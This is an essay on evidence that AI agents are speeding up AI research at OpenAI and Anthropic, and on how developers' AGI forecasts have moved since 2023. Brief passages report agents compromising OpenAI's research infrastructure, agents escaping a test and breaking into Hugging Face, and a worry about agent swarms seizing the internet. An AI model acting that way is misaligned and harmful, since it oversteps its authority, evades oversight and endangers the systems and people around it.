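eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that the 3.1 figure shows how much work OpenAI hands to agents, and that people still decide what needs doing. It shouldn't be read as three extra researchers per person. An agent that spends all night on a bad idea adds as much to the total as one that finds a serious bug. Token counts, which measure how much text the models produce, have the same weakness. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that OpenAI's median researcher generated more than 50 times as many tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as many, though OpenAI presumably didn't complete its legal work 13 times as fast.

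Spending is still some evidence that the agents are useful, because OpenAI could use the same chips for other things. But it is a poor basis for extrapolation. In *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, Emberson estimated for Epoch AI that researchers' usage had recently been doubling about every month. Another year at that pace would take the median researcher from $2,400 a day to nearly $10 million a day.

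Activity figures come a step closer to measuring research. In August, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the data began in January 2025. OpenAI notes that its computing power had also grown a lot, so the agents can't account for the whole increase. It also doesn't expect overall progress to keep pace with activity, because the work that is hardest to automate takes up a growing share of people's time. More lines of code also don't necessarily mean more useful work, a problem that came up with Amodei's prediction about AI writing 90% of code.

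Researchers at OpenAI were posting fewer questions in a main internal help channel, and one team had stopped holding office hours for people whose experiments had broken. These small changes are among the more persuasive signs because nobody had much reason to exaggerate them. They suggest that agents have taken over the chore of fixing research infrastructure. But high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of what agents produced, and a forecast of fully automated research depends on that fraction growing.

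Activity can also fall while ability rises. In July OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks after finding that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. In August it restricted work on its Astra model after early signs of critical hacking ability. The computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers offset about 85% of the drop by shifting computing power to other models. Projecting internal trends to March 2028 also requires assumptions about how often such restrictions will recur and how easily researchers can work around them.

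### How often the agents succeed

In the November report, OpenAI estimated that agents had completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks in October without human intervention, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI. Success varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that serves finished models to users.

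This is better evidence than agent hours, since an agent that runs all night and achieves nothing now counts as a failure. But OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed over the period, so better models and better choices about what to delegate could both explain the rise. If researchers had moved 43 of every 100 tasks from inference code to run monitoring, the 54-point gap between the two would have raised the overall success rate by 23 points (0.43 × 54) with no improvement in the agents. A shift that large is unlikely, but a smaller one is quite plausible, because OpenAI had already reported in September that monitoring was among the categories growing most. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement, if researchers who trust the agents more give them harder tasks of the same length.

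The grading adds more uncertainty. For its September figures, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge outcomes and left out those that were uncertain. If a third of tasks were uncertain and agents succeeded at 60% of the rest, the true success rate could be anything from 40% to 73%.

With those cautions, the November percentages can be used to estimate a rough time horizon for OpenAI's own work. Fitting the kind of curve METR uses to the middle of each range of task lengths (about 2.8 and 5.7 hours) suggests that agents succeeded unaided half the time on tasks of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 15 minutes in October. That length doubled about every five months, compared with every 3.6 months on METR's tasks. If that pace held, agents would complete half of three-day tasks unaided in about March 2028. OpenAI plans to have its automated AI researcher by then, but it expects the intern to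 handle tasks of a few days.

Each curve is based on two points, so the date could easily be off by a year. A company might also get a useful automated researcher without long unaided runs, by having agents check one another's work. But a straightforward extrapolation of OpenAI's success rates leads to a less capable system than the one OpenAI is targeting for March 2028.

Success rates on assigned tasks also don't measure the ability to choose which tasks to assign. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed complained about the agents' judgement and "AI slop". For GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with the ideas OpenAI had sampled, but for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, they said the company's coding agent Codex had helped produce key insights about pretraining. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. These are anecdotes, but they concern the skill that matters most to the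 2028 goal.

Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic weights tasks by how long they would take a person, and some of the ratings come from Claude itself. The 26% isn't comparable with OpenAI's 46%, because Anthropic's figure is a share of all its research work, while OpenAI's covers only the work its researchers chose to delegate.

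### What staff report and what trials find

A simpler way to find out how much AI helps is to ask its users, whose answers have risen quickly. In late 2025, heavy users at Anthropic reported a median uplift of 2x and a mean above 3x, though the LessWrong user wunan, who quoted these figures, doubted them. In April 2026, Anthropic published the poll of 130 staff about Mythos Preview, which had a geometric mean of 4x. (A few very high answers affect a geometric mean less than an ordinary one.) *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the average in informal Slack polls was 12x by October.

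METR has compared such answers with a controlled trial and a more careful survey. In the trial, which METR (2026) described in February, software developers listed tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. The survey, published in May, covered 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. METR asked them how much longer the same tasks would take without AI (speed) and, separately, how much more their work was worth with AI (value).

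| Period | Who, and what the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | METR's trial: speed on randomly assigned tasks | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Late 2025 | Heavy users at Anthropic: their own estimate | 2x (median) |
| March 2026 | 130 Anthropic staff: their own estimate | 4x (geometric mean) |
| February to April 2026 | METR's survey: speed | 3x (median) |
| February to April 2026 | METR's survey: value | 1.4x to 2x (medians of three questions) |
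| October 2026 | Anthropic staff in Slack polls: speed at their own work | 12x (average) |

The trial and the polls differ partly because the trial tested older tools on outside developers. The trial also probably understates the effect, because some developers stayed away expecting AI to help them, and those who took part held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have put off more people. METR thinks its figure is likely a lower bound, though the missing people and tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the error.

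The polls probably err in the opposite direction, by overstating the speed-up. In METR's earlier trial, in 2025, 16 developers overestimated AI's effect on their working time by about 40 percentage points on average. The polls also include work that people took on only because AI made it easy, which was Greenblatt's objection to Anthropic's 4x. METR gives the example of a researcher who has AI build an interactive dashboard for some data. The speed-up is large because building it by hand would have taken far longer, but the project hardly needed a dashboard. This is a good reason to prefer the value figures, which are about half as large, though even these may be too high. METR looked closely at seven people who had given at least two answers of 10x or more. It could see the resulting work in two cases, and in both it was confident that the person had overstated the gain.

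METR's survey also has weaknesses, including a response rate of about 2% among the people it emailed. Respondents estimated that their uplift had been 1.3x a year earlier and would reach 2.5x by March 2027, but the same people gave these estimates, so their consistency doesn't show that they are right. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. METR advises AI companies to ask about value instead of speed, and to ask managers instead of the people doing the work.

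For OpenAI's November report, 101 people said how much of their team's headcount they would hypothetically give up for three months of access to frontier agents. The median answer was 40%. If a team of ten gave up four people and got the same amount done, each remaining person would be doing about 1.7 times as much (10 ÷ 6). By the same arithmetic, a person who believed in a 12x effect should have been willing to give up eleven colleagues out of twelve. The 1.7x figure may be too low, because people have other reasons to keep their colleagues, but it falls within the range of METR's value answers.

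Staff surveys can also make AI look less capable than it is. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't easily replace an entry-level researcher, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the lowest probability an employee could choose was "<50% chance" within three months, so someone who thought 45% would have given the same answer as someone who thought 1%. Anthropic also told staff at the start of the survey that it would use the results to decide whether the model had reached a higher danger level.

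Five of the 16 had at first given a different answer. Anthropic messaged them to clarify, and four then chose the low option, while the fifth never answered the question directly. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed them hard, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. METR agreed that the risk was very low but called Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It relied instead on its own tests and on the lack of any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a science in the months it had been public. It also objected that AI could speed up research dramatically while people still set the direction, which a survey about replacing junior staff would miss.

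### When half the work speeds up

Even an accurate speedup figure for one kind of work doesn't apply to a whole research programme. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent coding and half spent deciding what to try, waiting for training runs and interpreting results. If AI makes the coding ten times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, the coding takes 5 days and the rest still takes 50. The whole project then takes 55 days, so it goes about 1.8 times faster.

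Making the coding 100 times faster would bring the total down only to 50.5 days. Keeping coding at ten times faster and doubling the speed of the other half would bring it down to 30 days. So once AI is very good at coding, a forecaster learns much more from gains in planning, judgement, or how much a researcher learns from each run than from further gains in coding.

By the same arithmetic, Anthropic's 12x can be consistent with a much smaller speedup for the company as a whole. If AI makes people 12 times faster at about 55% of the work of improving a model and doesn't help with the rest, the company improves its models about twice as fast.

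Researchers don't keep the mix of work fixed, however. Brinsa recounts that one at Anthropic told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If trying many ideas can partly replace choosing good ones, the formula understates the benefit. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, considered the opposite extreme, in which every unit of progress needs fixed amounts of coding and other work. If each took half of people's time before AI, even instant coding could at most double the useful code, because people would run out of time for the other work.

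Anthropic's code output has grown about eightfold, so either researchers are substituting code for other work or much of the new code adds little. Someone in the discussion of Kwa's post gave an example of the second possibility, saying their team could now test more product ideas at lower cost but found good ones about as often as before.

### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The most direct attempt to measure research progress is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team, working the equivalent hours of two or three full-time employees, studied the company from inside for eleven weeks. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined scores for unreleased models and data on computing power, headcount and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR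 Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of many benchmarks, the rate was 1.9 times as high, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) said the company was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but left out the restriction to well-specified tasks. It is uncertain whether the gain extends to open-ended work, and the same uncertainty limits the public benchmarks.

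METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. If the pace of progress rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of that increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.18, so AI multiplied the rate of progress by about 1.6 (1.9 ÷ 1.18). That is far below what staff report about their own work and close to the figure implied by OpenAI's headcount question.

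Readers can trust METR's verdict more than a company's own, but they can't redo its analysis because Anthropic controlled what was published. METR chose its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, which forecasters would most want to see. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

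Access to the private version of Anthropic's August report exposed one discrepancy. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The gap between these estimates and 2 is tiny, but Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to that number. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

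Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, goes further and thinks Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. METR's baseline may be too low for that comparison, because Anthropic seems to have had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. Anthropic told investors in a filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

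Cotra also notes that if the acceleration compounds, with better models speeding up the research that produces still better models, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. For the acceleration to compound, each round of improvement has to speed up research by more than the next round gets harder, and one doubling of the pace can't show whether a second will follow. Mowshowitz takes METR to have found no bottleneck or sharply diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration, but most of the evidence for this is redacted.

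Without compounding, METR's result changes the forecast dates much less. Recent public trends already include whatever speed-up AI has provided since October 2025. A forecaster who starts from METR's 3.6-month doubling time and then halves it because research is going twice as fast counts the same speed-up twice.

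## How the claims have changed since 2023

The evidence about AI progress has changed a great deal since 2023, so forecasts based on it should have changed too. But a predicted date can also move because time has passed and the event hasn't happened. A forecast's wording can become firmer or weaker while the predicted year stays the same.

The table groups the main claims by company. Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg co-founded the lab that became Google DeepMind. Where a speaker gave a time span such as "five years", the year in parentheses is that long after the statement.

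| Said in | Speaker | Capability | Date given | Strength of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | OpenAI | AI above expert level in most domains | Within ten years (2033) | "conceivable" |
| July 2023 | OpenAI | Superintelligence | This decade | "could" |
| December 2023 | OpenAI | Superintelligence | Within ten years (2033) | "could" |
| September 2024 | Altman | Superintelligence | A few thousand days (2030 or later) | "possible" |
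| January 2025 | Altman | AGI | None | "confident we know how to build" it |
| June 2025 | Altman | Systems that have novel insights | 2026 | "will likely" |
| October 2025 | OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | Target |
| March 2023 | Anthropic | Human-level performance at most intellectual tasks | Coming decade (2033) | "possibly" |
| October 2024 | Amodei | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest | "could" |
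| March 2025 | Anthropic | Powerful AI | Late 2026 or early 2027 | "expect" |
| January 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | One to two years (2027 to 2028), or much later | Possibility |
| February 2026 | Amodei | Powerful AI | One to three years (2027 to 2029) | Hunch |
| September 2026 | Amodei | A swarm of agents able to take over the internet | 6 to 12 months (2027) | Worry |
| 2011 and October 2023 | Legg | AGI | 2028 | 50% |
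| December 2025 | Legg | Minimal AGI | 2028 | 50% |
| November 2026 | Legg | Minimal AGI | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Earlier in 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | Three to five years (2029 to 2031) | Expectation |
| October 2026 | Hassabis | AGI | Two to three years (2028 or 2029) | Expectation |
| April 2024 | Musk | AI smarter than any one human | End of 2025 | "probably" |
| April 2024 | Musk | AI that exceeds all humans together | Five years (2029) | "probably" |
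| July 2026 | Musk | AI that exceeds all humans together | About five years (2031) | Flat prediction |
| August 2026 | Musk | Anything digital, at a superhuman level | End of 2027 | "will" |
| September 2026 | Musk | AI better than humans in every field | End of 2027, or 2028 at the latest | Flat prediction |

### OpenAI: from superintelligence to automated research

OpenAI's dates for superintelligence went back and forth. In May 2023, OpenAI said in a post about governing superintelligence that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed experts in most domains within ten years (*Openai Ceo Sam Altman Says Superintelligence Is A Few Thousand Days Away*). It shortened this to "this decade" when it launched Superalignment in July, then went back to ten years in its December call for grants. In September 2024, Altman wrote on his personal site that superintelligence was possible "in a few thousand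 days (!)" (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence could be just 'a few thousand days'*).

Readers turned Altman's "a few thousand days" into very different dates. VentureBeat pointed out that a thousand days is about 2.7 years, much sooner than most experts expected, but Altman had said a few thousand. Lockwood, who keeps a list of such predictions on a personal website, took the phrase to mean the shorter end of a decade and called it a shortened estimate. But two thousand days from the post would end in March 2030, three thousand in December 2032 and five thousand in June 2038, so Altman's estimate was probably longer than "this decade".

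All four statements can be true at once because each describes only a possibility, and something that could arrive by 2029 could also arrive by 2033. They therefore don't show that OpenAI kept changing its mind.

In January 2025 Altman sounded more confident but gave readers less to check. His essay *Reflections* said OpenAI was now confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it". VentureBeat (2025) noted that he attached no date. VentureBeat also gave OpenAI's definition of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", while TIME used the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about economically valuable work. Readers of the two articles could therefore come away with different ideas of what OpenAI claimed it knew how to build.

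*Reflections* contained one claim with a date, that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" in 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks it as missed. Altman evidently saw it differently, since he wrote in June 2025 that agents capable of real cognitive work had already arrived that year.

That remark comes from Altman's *The Gentle Singularity*, which opens with the claims that "the takeoff has started" and that humanity is close to building superintelligence. He gave dates only for smaller steps. Systems that could figure out novel insights would "likely" arrive in 2026, and robots that could do tasks in the real world "may" arrive in 2027. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, called this a bold prediction apart from the "may". The theorems that AI proved in the autumn of 2026 are enough to count the 2026 prediction, the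 more confident of the two, as correct.

Later in 2025 Altman called AGI "not a super-useful term", according to Lockwood. OpenAI's next dated claims were about research, with the intern due by September 2026 and the automated researcher by March 2028. When OpenAI published its figures on research in September 2026, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noticed that it used the abbreviation RSI, for recursive self-improvement, without explaining it, and guessed that this was "their new AGI". The term AGI is still in use, though. Lockwood quotes an interviewer who said Altman had told them, apparently in 2026, that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year.

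Altman has also begun to describe the singularity as already happening. "We are now, like, in the singularity," he said on a podcast on 25 July 2026. Riemer and Peter (2026) dispute this in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*. According to Fortune (2026), the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who helped popularise the word in 2005, expected human-level AI around 2029 and a merging of humans and computers around 2045. By Kurzweil's usage, the singularity would have come about 19 years early. Altman had used the word in his 2025 essay for something much milder, in which "wonders become routine". His podcast remark mostly reflects a change in the word's meaning, so reading it as an arrival date would wrongly suggest that OpenAI's timeline had suddenly shrunk to zero.

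### Anthropic: a firmer verb, then a wider window

In *Core Views on AI Safety* (March 2023), Anthropic expected AI to have a very large impact, "possibly in the coming decade", and thought it might match humans at most intellectual tasks. The company based this on the growth of computing power and on scaling laws. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei brought the earliest date for powerful AI forward to 2026. In February 2025 he wrote that it could arrive in 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly arrive by 2030.

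A month later, Anthropic used the words "we expect" in the web summary of its advice to the White House. In five months, the same date had gone from the earliest possible to roughly the most likely. The summary misquoted the October essay, so the firmer verb probably reflects loose wording rather than new evidence, and it is a poor basis for concluding that Anthropic's forecast shortened in early 2025.

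In 2026 Amodei again widened the range of dates he gave for powerful AI, first in his January essay and then in his February interview with Patel. After the essay, Semafor reported that powerful AI "could be two years away" but left out the possibility that it could take much longer.

By the autumn he was writing mainly about AI's speed and danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) reported that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. An incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face also alarmed him and led to his warning about a swarm seizing the internet. In that warning, he gave 6 to 12 months for a specific harmful ability to arrive, but didn't claim that anyone would use it.

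Amodei wrote in September that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) then proposed laws, including speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement". If companies or governments do slow development, advanced AI may arrive late because the policy worked rather than because the forecast was wrong. Developers who give dates should therefore state whether they assume a slowdown.

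### From AGI to powerful AI to recursive self-improvement

The shifts in terminology also changed what could count as a failed prediction. AGI is a single level of ability, while "powerful AI" is a list of abilities that a reader can check one by one. Recursive self-improvement is a process that can be under way for years without being complete.

Developers have used "recursive self-improvement" for every stage of the process. Altman saw a "larval version" in June 2025, and OpenAI saw "early signs" a year later, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*. In September 2026 Amodei wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry, and in November he wanted to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. A speaker can describe a process like this as both under way and still to come, so there is no date by which the prediction clearly fails.

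It does have the advantage that outsiders can measure parts of it, as METR did at Anthropic. A few claims about the complete version also have dates. Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, estimated a chance of over 60% that an AI able to build its own successor alone will exist by the end of 2028. In a report a month later, Anthropic described three futures and judged the most likely to be one in which AI keeps speeding up software engineering while people keep control of model research. The two views conflict unless people stay in charge of work that AI could do without them, or Anthropic had the years before 2028 in mind.

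### Plotting the predicted date against the date of the statement

These movements are easier to compare on a plot with the date of each statement on the horizontal axis and the predicted arrival date of the capability on the vertical axis. The slope is the change in the predicted date divided by the time between statements. A speaker who keeps to one date produces a flat line, while one who always says "in five years" produces a line that rises by one year per year. A falling line means the predicted date has moved earlier, so the expected wait has shrunk by more than the time that has passed.

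Musk has made nearly the same claim about all of humanity twice. In April 2024, he said AI would probably exceed all humans in five years, or by April 2029, according to remarks quoted in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* (Marcus, 2026). In July 2026, he told The Economist that it would take about five years, or until July 2031, according to Népszava's *Elon Musk* (2026). His predicted date moved 27 months later in the 27 months between the two statements.

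InternetUA's *Ілон Маск назвав терміни появи ШІ сильнішого за людство* (2026) reported that in June 2026 Musk said AI more powerful than humanity was four to five years away. Measured from his 2024 statement, his predicted date moved later by about half a year to a year for each year that passed. A date in 2031 is hard to reconcile with his earlier claim to be "100%" sure of 2030.

Musk's predictions of when AI will outdo individual people have slipped in a similar way. In April 2024 he said AI would probably be smarter than any one human around "the end of next year". On 31 August 2026 he said it would be able to do anything digital at a superhuman level, again by "the end of next year". The predicted date moved by 24 months in about 28, or roughly 0.85 months for each month that passed. Marcus, a longtime critic of AI forecasts, wrote that Musk had quietly pushed back the date from 2025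 to 2027.

AI Forecast Ledger marks the 2024 prediction as missed, and jessicata marks it as mostly false. The later date therefore can't be explained by the change in the predicted capability, even though doing everything digital better than anyone is harder than being smarter than any one person. According to *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* (Jin, 2026), the claim covered every field three weeks after the August post, with 2028 as the latest date.

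A slope of 1, where the predicted date moves back one year every year, doesn't prove bad faith. Suppose a forecaster thinks the capability has the same 13% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after five years is 0.87^5, or about 50%, so the forecaster can sincerely answer "about five years" every year until it does. This view makes sense for a discovery that depends on luck.

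The later date doesn't fit the reasons Musk gave. In 2024 he based his forecast on hardware, saying that the amount of new AI computing power was growing tenfold every year, if not every six to nine months. Even at the slower rate, it would have grown almost 180-fold by July 2026 (10^2.25), so by his argument the goal should have been much closer. If hardware grew more slowly than he thought, that would justify a later date, but it would also mean the premise of his 2024 forecast was wrong.

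Shane Legg's forecast has changed little. In October 2023 he gave AGI a 50% chance by 2028, the same estimate he had published on his blog in 2011, according to IBTimes UK's *Google AI Chief Predicts Artificial General Intelligence Will Be Achieved*. He repeated that estimate in December 2025, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. On 25 November 2026 he raised it to a provisional 65% for "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

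A forecaster whose date stays the same may still have learned something. A 50% chance spread evenly over the 17 years from 2011 is about 4% a year. The same 50% over the two years from December 2025 is 29% a year, and 65% over the last 13 months is about 60% a year. If Legg had still put the chance at 4% a year when he spoke in 2023, his 50% date would have moved to about 2040. Either he had come to expect much faster progress, or he had always expected most of the chance to fall in the late 2020s.

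Hassabis's estimate of the time left until AGI has fallen, though the record covers only a short period. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes a Wall Street Journal profile in which his estimate fell from 3–5 years to 2–3 years. The midpoint dropped by 18 months in less than ten months, so the predicted date moved at least eight months earlier. Other outlets report that he gave longer estimates at Davos and at a summit in India in February, which would make the decline steeper.

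### When a new definition changes the line

Whether Legg's forecast has stayed the same since 2011 depends on what he meant by AGI then. He now separates minimal AGI, an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, from full AGI, which covers the whole range of human thinking, including new scientific theories. In December 2025 he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. His 2011 estimate was probably about something much nearer to minimal AGI, since IBTimes UK quotes a summary that describes it as AI close to average human intelligence. If he meant full AGI instead, his date has slipped from 2028 to between 2031 and 2034, and using 2028 as the date for minimal AGI obscures the change.

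The distinction also shows that Google DeepMind's founders disagree more than their dates suggest. Hassabis defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. This resembles Legg's full AGI, but Hassabis expects it by 2028 or 2029, at least a year before the earliest date implied by Legg's December 2025 figures. Legg may have since moved his estimate closer to Hassabis's.

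Forecasters can also seem to have postponed a prediction when they have made a new one about a different capability. In August 2023 Amodei told Patel that AI might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation within two or three years. At Davos in January 2025 he again said two to three years, but this time for AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks. The second capability is much harder to achieve than the first, so the repeated timeframe doesn't show that Amodei's AGI is always two to three years off, as some critics have claimed.

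The line for powerful AI alone is harder to dismiss because the term stayed the same. The midpoint of the date in Anthropic's March 2025 summary can be taken as January 2027. Eleven months later, the midpoint of Amodei's one-to-two-year range was August 2027, and that of his one-to-three-year range was February 2028. The predicted date therefore moved later by 0.6 months for each month that passed, using the shorter range, or 1.2 months using the longer one. Two statements are too few to show that the date habitually slips, and Amodei had claimed less than Anthropic did in its March 2025 summary, but the predicted date did not move earlier.

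### The same plot in 2012

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, plotted older predictions of when AI would arrive. They took the 95 statements that gave a timeline from a database of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950. Armstrong then reduced each one to a single year for human-level AI. He used the midpoint of a range, the year by which someone gave a 50% chance, or the median answer of a group. If someone had predicted only superintelligence or only a partial AI, he used that year without adjusting it. The predictions varied so widely that gaps of fifty years between them were common.

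Armstrong and Sotala then tested two popular beliefs about such predictions. The first was that people expect AI to arrive just before they die, perhaps because it might save them. They rejected this because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the speaker's expected death. The second was that people always predict AI is 15 to 25 years away. Of the 62 predictions they classed as expert, 21 (34%) fell 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise added no value to the predictions.

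Armstrong and Sotala's comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the column they had used recorded how people arrived at their predictions, and that "expert authority" was one of eight possible entries. Five people, including Kurzweil, appeared in both groups. Sotala and Armstrong accepted the correction.

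In a new count, which appears in AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?*, Armstrong sorted people by occupation instead. Among researchers working specifically on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 47% for futurists, 27% for other AI researchers and 13% for everyone else. Predictions still clustered in that range, most strongly among the AGI researchers. They may have known more than the others, or may have chosen the field because they were already optimistic.

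The rule for converting statements into dates also matters. AI Impacts (2015) reread the same statements and separated dates by which speakers thought AI was likely to arrive from dates by which they thought it was unlikely to. Someone who says AI won't arrive by 2050 isn't predicting that it will arrive in 2051. "In about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" mean different things too, and Altman's phrase "a few thousand days" has the same ambiguity.

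Even with the right columns, the study couldn't show that individuals keep moving their dates, because it mostly compared different people. The resemblance to failed predictions is also weak evidence. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and there were no correct ones for comparison.

Developers' recent dates are nearer than the 15 to 25 years around which earlier forecasts clustered. One explanation for that cluster was that it let people work on something important without the risk of being proved wrong during their careers. Amodei, Hassabis, Legg and Musk have all named dates no later than 2031, most of them no later than 2029.

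Armstrong and Sotala's more useful idea for today may be their distinction between grind and insight. People can predict fairly well how long a lot of known work will take, but they can hardly predict when someone will have a new idea, such as one that solves the Riemann hypothesis (their example). They advised accepting a forecast based on grind only if the forecaster makes a good case that no new insights are needed. Altman asserted this in *The Gentle Singularity* when he wrote that "the least-likely part of the work is behind us", because the insights that led to GPT-4 and o3 would take AI very far. He offered no argument for it there. Clark tries to make the same case much more fully by arguing that most AI research is routine.

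### Whether the speaker announced the change

Forecasters should change their dates when they learn something new. Readers can distinguish such an update from moving the goalposts by checking whether the forecaster announced the change and gave a reason that others could examine. Cotra did both in her essay *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, where she gave her old figure and the result that had surpassed it. Greenblatt also did both when he nearly doubled his probability for 2028.

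Developers do this less often. Hassabis said plainly that he had changed his forecast ("I'm updating nearer and nearer"), but Kanchwala's account contains no evidence for the new window. Legg gives probabilities, so readers can at least see his forecast change, and his scale from minimal to full AGI lets others argue about what he means.

Amodei's change of mind about slowing down is the clearest example from a company leader. He wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models available then, and he named the two developments that had since persuaded him. He was less clear about the change in his forecast for powerful AI. According to Greenblatt, Clark confirmed in September 2025 that Anthropic still held something like its early 2027 forecast. Five months later, Amodei gave a window that extended into 2029,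 apparently without any notice that the forecast had changed.

OpenAI had a fair reason to stop relying on the term "AGI", since companies define it differently. A replacement is an improvement if it makes the speaker easier to prove wrong. Predicting an automated researcher by March 2028 does this, even without an agreed test, because it specifies a date and a job. Claiming to be "in the singularity" is not an improvement because it specifies neither.

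A date that slips by a year can also be an ordinary mistake. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months. Musk's two-year move is harder to excuse because he presented the 2027 date as a new prediction without explaining what had gone wrong with the one for 2025. Marcus offered to bet him a million dollars against each prediction, and Musk didn't respond either time.

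## What developers gain and lose by naming a date

Developers have incentives to name both early and late dates. An early date attracts investors, staff and political attention, while a late or vague one helps a developer avoid regulation, lawsuits and ridicule. When a speaker changes a date without explaining why, readers tend to suspect that money influenced the change. They may be right, but knowing that a company has an interest in its forecast doesn't tell them whether to adjust the date earlier or later.

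### What an early date can bring in

The best-documented case involves investors. In April 2023, TechCrunch reported on documents in which Anthropic sought as much as $5 billion over two years. It planned to spend $1 billion of this within 18 months on a model called Claude-Next, intended to be ten times as capable as the strongest AI at the time. According to the documents, the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles".

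A month earlier, in *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic had told the public that AI might match people at most intellectual tasks "possibly in the coming decade". The two statements are compatible, because one company could gain a permanent lead years before anyone builds human-level AI. But the one Anthropic gave investors was more urgent, since an investor who believed it couldn't wait for the next funding round, when the winners might already be settled. That prediction looks doubtful so far. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled against OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, which is hard to reconcile with either company being too far ahead to catch, though the prediction was mostly about the years after 2026.

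Early dates have also helped developers hire and lobby. OpenAI used its Superalignment announcement to recruit staff, and Anthropic asked for chip export controls and more electricity in its submission to the White House. An early date can also help safety researchers persuade their own company. Leike and Sutskever needed OpenAI's management to give them chips that other teams wanted, and it would have been harder to ask for a fifth of the company's chips to prepare for something not expected until 2060.

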